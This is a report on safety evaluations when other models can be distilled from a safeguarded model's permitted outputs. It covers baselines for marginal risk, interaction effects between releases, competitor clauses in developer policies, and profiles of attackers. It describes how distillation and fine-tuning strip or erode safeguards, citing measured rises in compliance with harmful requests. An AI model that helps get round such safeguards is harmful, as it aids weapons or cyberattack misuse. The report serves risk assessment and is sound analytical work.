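# Safety evaluations of one AI model when other models can be trained on its permitted outputs

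## What a safety evaluation covers and how one model learns from another

A safety evaluation tests what harm an AI model could do or help a person do. Developers of the most capable language models run these evaluations before release, sometimes with outside specialists, and focus on a few dangers such as biological weapons and attacks on computer systems. Assessors usually examine one model at a time and ask what a malicious user could get out of it. The developer then uses the findings to decide whether to release the model and with what protections.

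This practice overlooks harm that can come through a second model. Many companies offer a model as an online service and rely on refusals, filters and monitoring to block dangerous help. This report calls such a model a *safeguarded model*. Its *permitted outputs* are the answers that its safeguards classify as harmless and let through. Someone who collects enough of these outputs can use them to train another model, which may then have abilities that did not appear in tests of either original model.

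### What the tests measure

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts tests by their objective in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (December 2024). A *maximal capability evaluation* looks for the upper limit of what a model can do. Testers use a version without guardrails and may try anything that raises its score, including extra training, careful prompting and added software tools. If the model still fails at the dangerous task, the developer can claim that it lacks the ability, and that claim doesn't depend on any safeguard working. If the model succeeds, the developer learns which protections it needs. Developers often set a *capability threshold* in advance, a level of dangerous ability at which stricter rules apply, and use this kind of test to check whether a model has reached it.

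The claim that a model "lacks the ability" to do something is usually stronger than the evidence. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *Safety by Measurement*, a review of evaluation methods, warn that benchmarks (standard question sets, usually with automatic scoring) often fail to establish true upper bounds on ability. A tester has shown only that a certain amount of effort did not bring the ability out. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to pick a specific attacker, for instance one who has stolen the model but has little computing power or data for training it further, rather than assume unlimited resources. This keeps the test feasible, but the result then holds only for attackers with the same limits. If the imagined attacker has no stronger model to learn from, the result does not cover attackers who have one.

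A *safeguard evaluation* comes later, with the refusals and filters in place. Testers act as malicious users, mostly by varying their prompts, to test a different claim, that a person who puts in a given amount of effort through a given interface gets no more than a certain amount of dangerous help. Neither kind of evaluation can replace the other. A very capable model can pass a safeguard evaluation, and so can a weak model with poor safeguards, because it can give little dangerous help.

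The Forum recommends repeating safeguard tests when the developer changes the training data or the protections, trains the model further, gives it a new tool or builds it into a larger system. These are all changes to the model or the product around it, and the list doesn't include a new model from another company.

Both kinds of test score the model, while an *uplift study* scores people. Uplift is how much a resource improves a person's (or a model's) ability to do a harmful task. In the Forum's example, one group works with an AI model and a control group has only web search. The difference between their results gives some indication of the *marginal risk*, which is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other resources already make possible. Those existing models and resources are the *baseline*. Because the control group has no AI model, the study can't show what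 the new model adds for someone who already has another one.

### Training one model on another's answers

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or *weights*, that determine the probability of each possible next piece of text. Training adjusts these numbers. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of a task. For example, a town archive might want a small model to catalogue old letters on the archive's own computers, but the model mixes up dates and places. The archivist writes catalogue entries for two thousand letters, and a training program gradually adjusts the model's weights to make each entry a more probable response to its letter. The model then does better on letters it has never processed.

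Now suppose the archivist has no time to write two thousand entries and asks a large commercial model to write them. The training runs as before, but the examples now reflect the large model's skill at reading and dating letters, and the small model learns some of that skill. Training one model, the *student*, on the outputs of another, the *teacher*, is called *distillation*.

Distillation traditionally often meant training the student on the teacher's probabilities, which carry more information than the words the teacher produces, according to a commentary by LawAI, a legal research institute. In the current policy debate, the term is broader and means prompting a model for outputs that can be used to train a different one, as Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee. The difference matters for risk because a company distilling its own model has access to the probabilities and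 everything else inside the model, while a customer of a hosted service may have only the text.

Most distillation is routine. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions that anyone can download, and the Allen Institute for AI, which used distillation in developing its Olmo 3 model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls distillation *authorized* when it happens within a company or under an open model's permissive licence. *Adversarial distillation* is distillation without the permission of the teacher's developer. The Forum says it often involves covert or indirect access, a breach of the developer's terms, and a student trained on outputs alone. CNAS uses the term only for extraction that serves a foreign adversary. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated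 model-distillation campaign* applies it more broadly to systematic, unauthorized use of a model's outputs or reasoning. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all reported such campaigns against their services.

Permission to train on a model's outputs matters a lot to lawyers and competitors but less to someone judging danger, because a student model trained under a generous licence can be just as capable, and have just as few safeguards, as one trained in breach of contract.

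The student in the archive example is unguarded because it doesn't acquire the large model's protections. The large model can refuse dangerous requests, but cataloguing letters never calls for a refusal, so the two thousand entries contain none for the student to learn from. The filters and the staff who watch for abusive accounts stay with the company that runs the service. If the student already had refusals of its own, the new training can weaken them, since it changes the weights that produce them.

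Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, measured this wearing down. They took three small models that already refused most harmful requests, and trained each on harmless general instructions with a larger model of the same family as teacher. Training minimised the sum

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{CE} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{KD}.$$

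$\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ grows when the student gives a low probability to the reference answer, and $\mathcal{L}_{KD}$ grows when the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which weights the two equally. They also tried two ways of formatting the training text. With the more damaging format, the Llama student's score on a measure of ordinary instruction-following rose from 19.84 to 29.03, but its rate of compliance with harmful requests in one standard test set also rose, from 12.18% to 39.75%. The Gemma student's compliance rate on another test set rose from 16.04% to 51.36% with this format. With the milder format, it rose only to 19.18%, but the gain in instruction-following was also smaller.

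Much of this damage comes from fine-tuning itself rather than from the teacher. When Budathoki and colleagues fine-tuned the Gemma student on the reference answers alone, without a teacher, its compliance rose to 53.18%, slightly more than with distillation. For Llama, the teacher did make things worse (39.75%, against 22.50% without one). The students were small by current standards, at two to three billion parameters, and they trained on the teacher's full probabilities, which an outsider may not have. The experiment supports the modest claim that harmless training data can make a small model both more skilled and less inclined to refuse.

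Other results are mixed. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-trained ones. With distillation, the rate of toxic answers to benign prompts rose slightly, from 17.72% to 20.28%, and the rate of stereotyped answers to benign prompts roughly doubled, from 4.91% to 10.50%, but the rate of private information leaks in one test fell from 96.53% to 49.70%. In *DART* (2026), a study of how models handle questions about demographic groups, the student picked up the teacher's reasoning but not the restraint that kept the teacher's answers safe. The researchers hypothesise that distillation may pass on explicit task knowledge but lose implicit limits on behaviour. Safe behaviour sometimes survives distillation, but an assessor can't count on it. These experiments also don't establish how much harmless answers raise a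 student's ability at a harmful task, which needs to be measured separately.

### Two decisions about release

A developer can offer a finished model as a safeguarded service or publish its weights. A model with published weights is called an *open-weight model*, and anyone can download, run and change it.

Developers have fewer means of control over open-weight models than over closed ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says that developers of closed models rely on training that discourages harmful answers, classifiers that screen content, and enforcement of usage policies. Screening and enforcement require a company to control the user's access to the model, which it can't do once the user has downloaded the weights. That leaves only the training, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), safeguards are much easier to remove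 from open-weight models than from closed ones. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning.

Publishing weights has advantages. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, list several, including independent scrutiny, safety research that needs access to the parameters, on-premises use where sensitive data must stay on site, and adaptation to languages that large companies neglect. They also stress that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can undo the release.

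Each decision changes the risk of the other, because a hosted service supplies a possible teacher and an open-weight release supplies a possible student. Suppose a test of some dangerous skill is scored from 0 to 100. A hosted model scores 80 without its safeguards, but with them it gives a malicious user only as much help as a model scoring 5 would. A separate open-weight model scores 30, even after determined fine-tuning on data from other sources. One team approves the service based on the 5, and another approves the open-weight model based on the 30. Then someone trains the open-weight model on the service's permitted outputs, and it scores 50. Neither team could have measured this score in its own tests, because the newly trained model did not exist yet.

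The releases can come in either order. A new service lets people build more capable models from weights they have already downloaded, and a new open-weight model lets them do the same with answers they have already saved. The company behind the service can tighten its filters later, but that does not affect the saved answers. Capable models to train are also readily available. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the leading proprietary ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that, even without distillation, malicious actors may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in a similar closed one.

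### The assumption behind testing one model

A developer who approves a model's release based on tests of that model alone is making an assumption, which is easier to examine in notation. Let $E$ be the baseline, meaning everything people can already use, including other models. Let $M$ be the new model in the form the developer will release. For an actor with given skills and money, let $R(S)$ be the most dangerous help the actor can get from a set of resources $S$, including help from any model the actor could make by training one model in $S$ on the outputs of another.

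Testing the model alone estimates $R(\{M\})$. The marginal risk of the release, for that actor, is

$$R(E \cup \{M\}) - R(E).$$

To judge the marginal risk from separate tests, an assessor has to suppose that

$$R(E \cup \{M\}) = \max\big(R(E),\, R(\{M\})\big).$$

The assumption is that nobody can do better with several models than with the most dangerous one alone. In the invented example, with the open-weight model already in circulation, this assumption gives a maximum of 30, so the new service seems to add nothing. The true figure is 50, so the service has added 20.

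The supposition is correct if every available student is too weak to benefit from the permitted outputs, or if the actor can't afford the training. In either case, the two sides of the equation are equal. But testing $M$ alone can't establish this, because it depends on $E$ and the actor.

Testing a model alone can miss risks even when no other model is trained on its outputs. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that people can misuse models in combination even when each appears safe when tested alone. They concluded that developers must keep reviewing a deployment for as long as the model is in use, because every new system in the environment creates new combinations.

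The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes relative capability assessments, which already compare a new model's abilities with those of previously evaluated models to infer its relative risk. An assessor who allows for distillation also has to treat the older models as possible students and teachers, and has to say which of them the result takes into account, since $E$ grows whenever anyone releases a model. Readers of any evaluation should therefore ask which claim it is valid for and relative to which other models.

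## Choosing what to compare a release with

To judge what a release would change, a developer has to compare the new model's score on a dangerous task with what users can already score without it. Suppose the new model lets a malicious user score 45 out of 100. The release changes little if the same user can already score 43 with models that anyone can download, but it changes a lot if the user can only score 10 today. Marginal risk is the risk with the release minus the risk without it, so it depends on what the assessor puts in the baseline.

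Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this subtraction into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They thought researchers reached opposite conclusions about open foundation models, their name for general-purpose open-weight models, partly because those researchers made different assumptions and didn't state what they were comparing the models with. For example, open language models can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information is on the public internet, so someone who compares the model with a search engine will worry less than someone who compares it with nothing.

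### The six steps

The method adapts threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to sexual images that people create of others without their consent by altering pictures digitally:

1. Identify the threat. The assessor names the misuse, the people who might attempt it, their resources and the way they would do it. In this case they are mostly individuals or online groups who target public figures or people they know.
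2. Describe the existing risk without open models. Image editors had long made such pictures possible, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. Describe the existing defences. Social media platforms can take the images down, and a nonprofit coordinates removals between them. But the software runs on ordinary consumer devices and had already spread widely.
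4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict one specific person, and a non-expert can use the result much more easily than an image editor. Kapoor and colleagues point to several real incidents.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against the new risk. Stopping the spread of general image models isn't feasible, since many run on a phone or laptop. Cracking down on models tailored to this purpose is.
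6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if future models have strong safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones they already have.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models add considerable risk here. They applied the same steps to automated searches for software flaws and found a low marginal risk, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools.

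That was in February 2024. In September 2026, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, given the right tools and access, without a person guiding each step. Astra isn't an open-weight model, but an assessor who repeated the exercise now would have to redo the steps on existing risk and existing defences, and might not get the same answer.

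Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier misuse studies against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six can't show by themselves that open models increase the risk to society, though their findings may still be correct. Tse and colleagues write that most current evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing ones.

Even a complete analysis would not settle whether to release a model. The method cannot weigh the added risk against the benefits or count what people lose if the developer withholds the model, and it covers only kinds of misuse that someone has already thought of. The subtraction is also difficult. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it complex and dependent on context, because the assessor has to estimate how a system will change risk after its release.

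Training on permitted outputs changes what the steps must cover. The threat now includes a person who trains one model on another's answers, which takes different resources from typing prompts. The existing risk includes every student model that such a person could already train. Kapoor and colleagues also warn assessors not to assume that a closed release is intrinsically safer, and want them to examine how well its defences work. Here that examination has to cover what other models can learn from the permitted outputs.

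### Four possible baselines

The six steps don't specify a baseline, and Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with hypothetical situations as well as the present one. An assessor could compare a new model with the internet alone, with existing open-weight models as their developers published them, or with those models after *worst-case fine-tuning*, which means training a model to be as dangerous as possible and measuring the result. The assessor could also compare it with existing open-weight models trained on the permitted outputs of current safeguarded services.

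The invented scores below show how much the choice of comparison matters. Each score is the best result a malicious user could get on one dangerous task. Suppose one developer wants to publish a new open-weight model, another wants to launch a new safeguarded service, and each is willing to raise that score by at most 20 points.

| What people already have | Score now | With the new open-weight model | With the new service |
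|---|---|---|---|
| The internet alone | 10 | 45 (adds 35) | 10 (adds 0) |
| Open-weight models as published | 15 | 45 (adds 30) | 15 (adds 0) |
| Open-weight models after worst-case fine-tuning | 30 | 45 (adds 15) | 52 (adds 22) |
| Open-weight models trained on permitted outputs | 50 | 55 (adds 5) | 52 (adds 2) |

The new open-weight model looks too dangerous compared with the internet or published models, but acceptable compared with models that someone has already modified. The service looks harmless if the assessor assumes that people can't train models. If the assessor assumes they can, the service adds 22 points when it is the first whose answers are useful for training, but only 2 when answers from current services are already nearly as useful.

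#### The internet alone

Uplift studies with a web-search control group already make this comparison. Kapoor and colleagues cite two such studies from 2024, by Mouton and colleagues and by Patwardhan and colleagues. Neither found that language models significantly increased access to the information needed for a biological attack. These results were soon outdated. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with extra safeguards.

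The main advantage of this baseline is that it is fixed, so a developer can't make a dangerous model look harmless by comparing it with other dangerous models. OpenAI and Anthropic both use similar fixed reference points. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for managing severe risks, sets a "High" capability threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has a similar purpose, has a threshold for novel weapons that depends on whether a model can replace scarce human experts. Anthropic's example of a world without that help is one where the best AI models are those of 2023.

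A fixed baseline works well for measuring how dangerous a model is but poorly for measuring what its release would change, because the result includes everything that earlier models can already do. It also makes a well-filtered service look harmless regardless of what another model could learn from its answers, because the comparison doesn't include a model trained on them.

#### Open-weight models as published

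Testing published models gives a more current picture, and anyone can repeat the tests. The result is about right for people who use models without modifying them, but it underestimates what a determined malicious user could do, because the published models still refuse harmful requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* counts thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards. If someone shares such a model, other people can use it without knowing how to train one.

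This row of the table also contains a mistake. The assessor tested the old models as published but the new one after fine-tuning, which assumes that malicious users could fine-tune the new model but not the old ones. If the new model scores 20 as published, the like-for-like difference is 5 points instead of 30, and the release passes.

#### Open-weight models after worst-case fine-tuning

Fine-tuning both the old and the new models removes this unfairness. OpenAI's framework already calls for fine-tuning tests when the company plans to release a model's weights, and OpenAI tested adversarially fine-tuned versions of its gpt-oss models.

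Equal treatment is harder than it sounds, though, because a test result is only a lower bound on ability, as OpenAI accepts in its framework. Let $m_1$ be the measured score with the release and $m_0$ the measured score without it, and let $R_1$ and $R_0$ be the true scores. Then

$$R_1 \ge m_1 \quad\text{and}\quad R_0 \ge m_0,$$

but these inequalities put no limit on $R_1 - R_0$. In the table, the measured difference is $45 - 30 = 15$. If more work would bring the new model up to 60 and the old ones only to 32, the true difference is 28. If it would bring them to 47 and 42, the true difference is 5.

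A developer who wants to claim that a release adds *at most* 15 points needs a high estimate of the score with the release and a low estimate of the score without it. This means counting only what someone has achieved with the old models, while assuming that people will get more out of the new one than the testers did. A developer has an incentive to do the opposite, by spending months testing the old models and a week testing the new one.

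#### Open-weight models trained on permitted outputs

If current services teach anything useful, this baseline comes closest to what a skilled person can do today. It's also the right one for measuring what a new service adds to existing ones. Compared with fine-tuned models alone, the service in the table appeared to add 22 points, but 20 of those were already available from its competitors.

This baseline is easy to inflate. Nobody knows that the score is 50 until somebody trains the student and tests it. A developer who guesses can guess too high, which makes almost any release look small. The score of 50 also applies only to people who can collect the outputs and do the training. For everyone else the baseline stays at 30 or below, unless someone shares a student they have trained. Because the baseline rises with every release, a series of small additions can add up to a large one.

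A developer should therefore give at least two numbers, because someone who sees only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion. In the table, the new open-weight model reaches 55, which is 45 points above the internet alone and 5 points above what people could already do by training existing models. The 45-point difference suggests that the task is now within reach of people who could not have managed it before AI, which matters to governments and anyone responsible for defences. The 5-point difference suggests that withholding this one model would not help much.

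### What two models add together

Choosing a baseline partly means deciding which release came first. In the earlier example of one safeguarded model and one open-weight model, the open model alone scores 30, and training it on the safeguarded model's permitted outputs raises this to 50. We now assume that a malicious user can score 10 using the internet, and that the safeguarded model alone gives no dangerous help beyond that.

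| | Without the safeguarded model | With the safeguarded model |
|---|---|---|
| Without the open model | 10 | 10 |
| With the open model | 30 | 50 |

If the open model comes out first, it adds 20 points, and the safeguarded model then adds another 20. If the safeguarded model comes out first, it adds nothing, and the open model then adds 40. The models and the final level of 50 are the same in both cases, but each model's marginal risk depends on which came out first.

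Separate evaluations, each using the internet as a baseline, would find that the safeguarded model adds 0 and the open model adds 20. That accounts for 20 of the 40 points. The rest is the interaction between the models:

$$50 - 30 - 10 + 10 = 20.$$

The two evaluations fill in three of the table's four cells, and those three don't determine the fourth. It could be 30 if the open model learned nothing from the permitted outputs, or 70 if it learned a lot. To find out, someone has to train the open model on those outputs and test it.

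It's tempting to ask how much of the 40 points is "really" due to each model. One answer comes from the theory of cooperative games, which deals with how to divide the result of a joint effort. The *Shapley value* of a participant is the average of what it adds over every order in which the participants could have arrived, with each order counted equally. Here there are two orders:

$$\text{open model: } \frac{20 + 40}{2} = 30, \qquad \text{safeguarded model: } \frac{0 + 20}{2} = 10.$$

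Each model's share is what it adds on its own (20 and 0 points) plus half of the interaction (10 points). The shares sum to the full 40 and don't depend on which model was released first. This might be a reasonable way to divide the cost of monitoring for misuse, for example.

The developer's share of 10 is a poor guide to whether to release. If the open model is already out, launching the safeguarded model raises the score by the full 20. The share is lower because it averages in the case where the safeguarded model came first, which didn't happen.

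The shares also depend on treating a test score as an amount of harm. Suppose real harm becomes possible only above a score of 40. Neither model would then be enough alone, but the two together would be. Whichever came second would make the difference, so the Shapley value would divide responsibility equally instead of three to one. An assessor who adds up points should first check that they track harm, particularly near a capability threshold.

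### When a competitor has already released something similar

Developers' own safety rules also use comparisons with other models. Under OpenAI's framework, if another company releases a model with High capability, or the more dangerous "Critical" capability, without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in the same area. It must rigorously confirm that the release has happened, judge that lowering the requirements doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. To avoid what it calls "a race to the bottom on safety", it must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support this claim.

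In OpenAI's ordinary reviews, its internal Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether a new model's safeguards are good enough. OpenAI doesn't attach the same conditions to that review. It therefore uses two baselines. It can class a model as dangerous by comparing it with the tools available in 2021, then decide how much protection is enough partly by looking at what others have released since.

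The clause is in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach, and *Path to Astra* linked to the 2025 update in September. But the clause may change, because Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was on the way. OpenAI's recent decisions have mostly gone in the stricter direction. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), from November, describes the company pausing internal training and holding back a model when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

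Instead of including an equivalent list of conditions in the main part of its policy, Anthropic has changed what it promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks below acceptable levels. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever other companies do. It says it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally and unconditionally", but it has committed to stay in line with them where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

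Under their rules, OpenAI may relax a requirement if a competitor behaves badly, while Anthropic takes on more than its company plan includes if its competitors behave well.

People disagree about how big a change this was for Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewriting points out that earlier versions had always warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, but accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause even if other developers didn't. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi says that the company broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Mentioning a condition without emphasising it won't do much to correct people who read a safety commitment as unconditional.

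#### The case for such clauses

If a dangerous capability is already freely available, extra restrictions on one company's service inconvenience its legitimate users and may prevent very little harm, because malicious users will go elsewhere. OpenAI makes a version of this argument when it says that a competitor's release could limit how much its own safeguards can reduce risk.

Anthropic argues that the overall risk depends on many developers across the industry. It says that if a careful developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

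I think both arguments have some force. OpenAI's supports relaxing a particular safeguard that has stopped working, and someone could check whether it has. Anthropic's supports staying in the race, which depends on a much harder judgement about what the world would be like if the company fell behind.

#### Each developer can cite the other

Suppose the open model from the earlier example is already out, and two companies run safeguarded services. Training on the permitted outputs of either service is enough to raise the open model's score from 30 to 50, and using both gives no further gain. Each company can correctly say that its own service adds nothing, and that tightening its filters alone would achieve nothing, because the other service's outputs would be enough. Yet the two services together add 20 points, and if both companies tightened their filters before anyone collected the outputs,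 the score would stay at 30.

The Shapley value doesn't fix the calculation. Each service adds 20 points in only one of the six possible orders of release, the one where it comes directly after the open model and before the other service, so its average is $20/6 \approx 3.3$. The open model's average rises to about 33.3. The two services' combined share is 6.7, less than the 10 that one service had when it was the only one, although the harm they make possible is the same.

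OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its competitor blocks the simplest form of this, because two companies can't both be more protective than each other. If both followed the rule, the stricter one could relax until it was only slightly stricter than the other, and the laxer one couldn't use the clause. Protections might fall to about the level of the laxest developer, but the clause wouldn't lower them further. A third company with no such rule could still lower that level for everyone.

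The condition also requires a way to rank safeguards. One company might refuse more requests while another checks its customers more carefully, and each could sincerely claim to be more protective.

Anthropic's plan for its own protections avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a competitor's level. Its conditional commitments have a different weakness, since several developers could each wait to be confident about the others before acting. Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all the relevant developers. In the meantime, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's regular Risk Reports should make it harder to excuse risks by pointing to competitors, because the reports assess both overall and marginal risk.

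Distillation also weakens the case for relaxing safeguards because it can make two models *complements*, each making the other more useful. The usual argument for relaxing them treats a competitor's model as a *substitute*, so a company's safeguards matter less if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. In the two-model example, the open model's release raised what the safeguarded service added from 0 to 20. A company that responded by loosening its filters would do so just when its permitted outputs had become more dangerous.

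Which description fits depends on how capable the competitor's model is. At 30 it has a lot to learn from the permitted outputs, but if it scored 80, as high as the service's own model without safeguards, it would probably have little to learn, and relaxing the safeguards might do little harm. OpenAI's clause applies only when the competitor's model has High or Critical capability, which makes the substitute case more likely. But a model that has only just reached one of these levels may still improve by learning from a stronger model. Before accepting that a relaxation wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, a reviewer should ask for the results of training the competitor's model on the answers that the relaxed service would permit.

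## Judging who could train on the outputs

A high score for an open-weight model trained on permitted outputs matters only if somebody can do the training, so an assessor has to work out who could. Developers' safety policies give little help. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) collected the phrases that twelve developers use for people who might misuse a model for weapons or cyberattacks. One developer, Magic, was unusually specific, describing an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months, and $1 million to spend on computing power. Others write of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without explaining the terms, and a few describe no attacker. In the phrases Zhang quotes, only G42 mentions fine-tuning, and no company mentions training one model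 on another's outputs.

A test result holds only for attackers like the one the testers assumed, so readers can compare two companies' results only if each company describes the attacker it assumed.

### Describing an actor

Zhang replaces the vague labels with six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers. The table gives the lowest and highest tier of each. Its last two columns apply the attributes to distillation, treating training a student model separately from using one that someone else has published, because training takes much more.

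| Attribute | Lowest and highest tier | To train a student | To use a published student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Prompts models through existing interfaces; makes breakthroughs in the field | Can change a model's weights | Can run a downloaded model, or prompt one that someone else runs |
| Knowledge of the harmful subject | None; intuitive mastery | Enough to judge the teacher's answers | Enough to follow the student's help |
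| Organisation | One to four people; an institution of 100 or more | Possibly one person, if the student is small | One person |
| Infrastructure | Public resources, including rented computing power; large permanent facilities | Computing power for training | Computing power for running the model |
| Money | Under $1,000; over $10 million | Depends mostly on the size of the student and the number of answers | Little |
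| Time | Under a day; over six months | Enough to collect answers, train and test | Enough to download the model |

Zhang puts fine-tuning in the fourth of the five skill tiers. That would exclude most people, but a group that lacks the skill can hire someone who has it, so the assessor has to look at money and skill together.

Cost doesn't exclude many groups either. Zhang estimates that a set of specialised chips for fine-tuning costs between $50,000 and $1 million, and that large-scale malicious fine-tuning costs between $1 million and $10 million. Zhang also cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Few of those plotters could have bought the chips, but a group can rent computing power instead, and a small student model needs less of it.

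The taxonomy has no separate attribute for access to a hosted model. An assessor worried about distillation should add one, since a group with skill and chips still needs answers to train on. The tiers could run from no access, to one ordinary customer account, to many accounts at once, to a copy of answers that somebody else has already collected. Zhang designed the table so that others could add rows.

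Filling in a profile takes judgment. One of Zhang's two examples is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone for several months with a shared university laboratory and less than $1,000. Zhang puts this person in the second skill tier, among people who run models on their own equipment, but also describes them as having little experience beyond consumer AI products, which sounds more like the lowest tier. The difference matters for distillation because someone in the second tier could download a published student model and use it alone, while someone in the lowest tier would need another person to run it.

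The other example is a group of five criminals with $50,000 to $1 million. They could afford to hire a specialist, but they plan for a week at most, which leaves little time to collect answers and train a model. Neither the researcher nor the criminals seem likely to train a student model themselves, so an assessor who considered only these two profiles might conclude that distillation adds no risk.

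Zhang wants developers to write down attacker profiles before testing and match the tests to them. A test for people who only prompt the model might try to get around its refusals, while a test for people who can change its weights could include fine-tuning. Committing in advance makes it harder for a developer to settle on a weak imaginary attacker after seeing the results. This seems right to me, though Zhang hasn't yet tried the taxonomy in a real evaluation. The taxonomy also describes only what people can do, so the assessor still has to estimate how many such people exist and how many of them want to cause harm.

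### One group can change the risk from everyone else

Profiles describe actors separately, but a published model can pass one actor's abilities to all the others. In the invented scores from the last section, someone who uses open-weight models without modifying them scores 15 on a dangerous task. A skilled group can reach 30 by fine-tuning such a model, and 50 by training it on the permitted outputs of a safeguarded service.

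If the skilled group keeps its student private, the service adds 20 points for that group and nothing for anyone else. If the group publishes the student, everyone who can run it may score up to 50. Without the service, the group could have published only its 30-point model, so the service adds up to 20 points for these people too. Some of them will get less out of the student than its makers did, and it doesn't provide a laboratory or materials.

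The assessor therefore needs to estimate the chance that at least one capable group publishes. If $n$ groups can do the training and each independently publishes with probability $p$, that chance is

$$q = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If twenty groups each have an independent 5% chance, $q$ is about 64%. For someone who can't train a model, the service adds an average of up to $20q$, or about 13 points, even though most of the groups will probably publish nothing. But if the groups all depend on the same service and the same open-weight model, they may succeed or fail together, and $q$ could be as low as 5%.

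The publisher could be a company that wants customers or a hobbyist who wants recognition, with no intention of causing harm. The person who later misuses the model doesn't have to know how to train one. An assessor who looks only for people with both the skill and the intention to cause harm will miss cases where one party trains the model and another misuses it.

A group could also publish the answers it has collected instead of a trained model. That would help fewer people, because anyone using the answers would still have to train a model themselves.

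### Commercial copying and narrow misuse

Most public evidence about unauthorized distillation concerns rival AI companies. These companies want different things from a teacher model than a terrorist group training a weapons assistant would, though people often discuss the two cases together.

A rival laboratory wants a product that is good at many things customers will pay for. It needs a strong student model, experienced staff, a very large number of answers and a lot of computing power. According to CNAS, export controls on advanced chips have left China with a large and growing deficit in computing power, which gives its developers a reason to look for methods that need less of it. Testing whether the copying worked would require comparing the laboratory's new model with the one it would have built without the copied answers.

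A malicious group seeking one harmful skill can start from an open-weight model and train it for that task alone. It may need far fewer answers than a developer building a competitive product, though only experiments can establish how many. It does need someone who can tell good answers from bad ones, and it may need equipment and materials to act on the student model's help. The most useful evidence would come from training an available student on permitted outputs and testing it on the harmful task. Intelligence about which groups are attempting this would also help.

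Evaluators can learn a lot about the laboratory from account records, but much less about the malicious group. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the signs of a distillation campaign as huge volume, repetitive requests and a focus on what is most valuable for training. Collecting a small set of answers might not produce these signs, so the lack of public reports about small groups is only weak evidence that none exist.

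Commercial copying can still make narrow misuse easier. If a laboratory improves its model by distillation and then publishes the weights, a malicious group gets a better model to start from without collecting any answers itself. Some abilities that laboratories want, such as coding, are also useful to attackers. The added risk depends on how much the copying improved the model.

### The campaigns that companies reported in 2026

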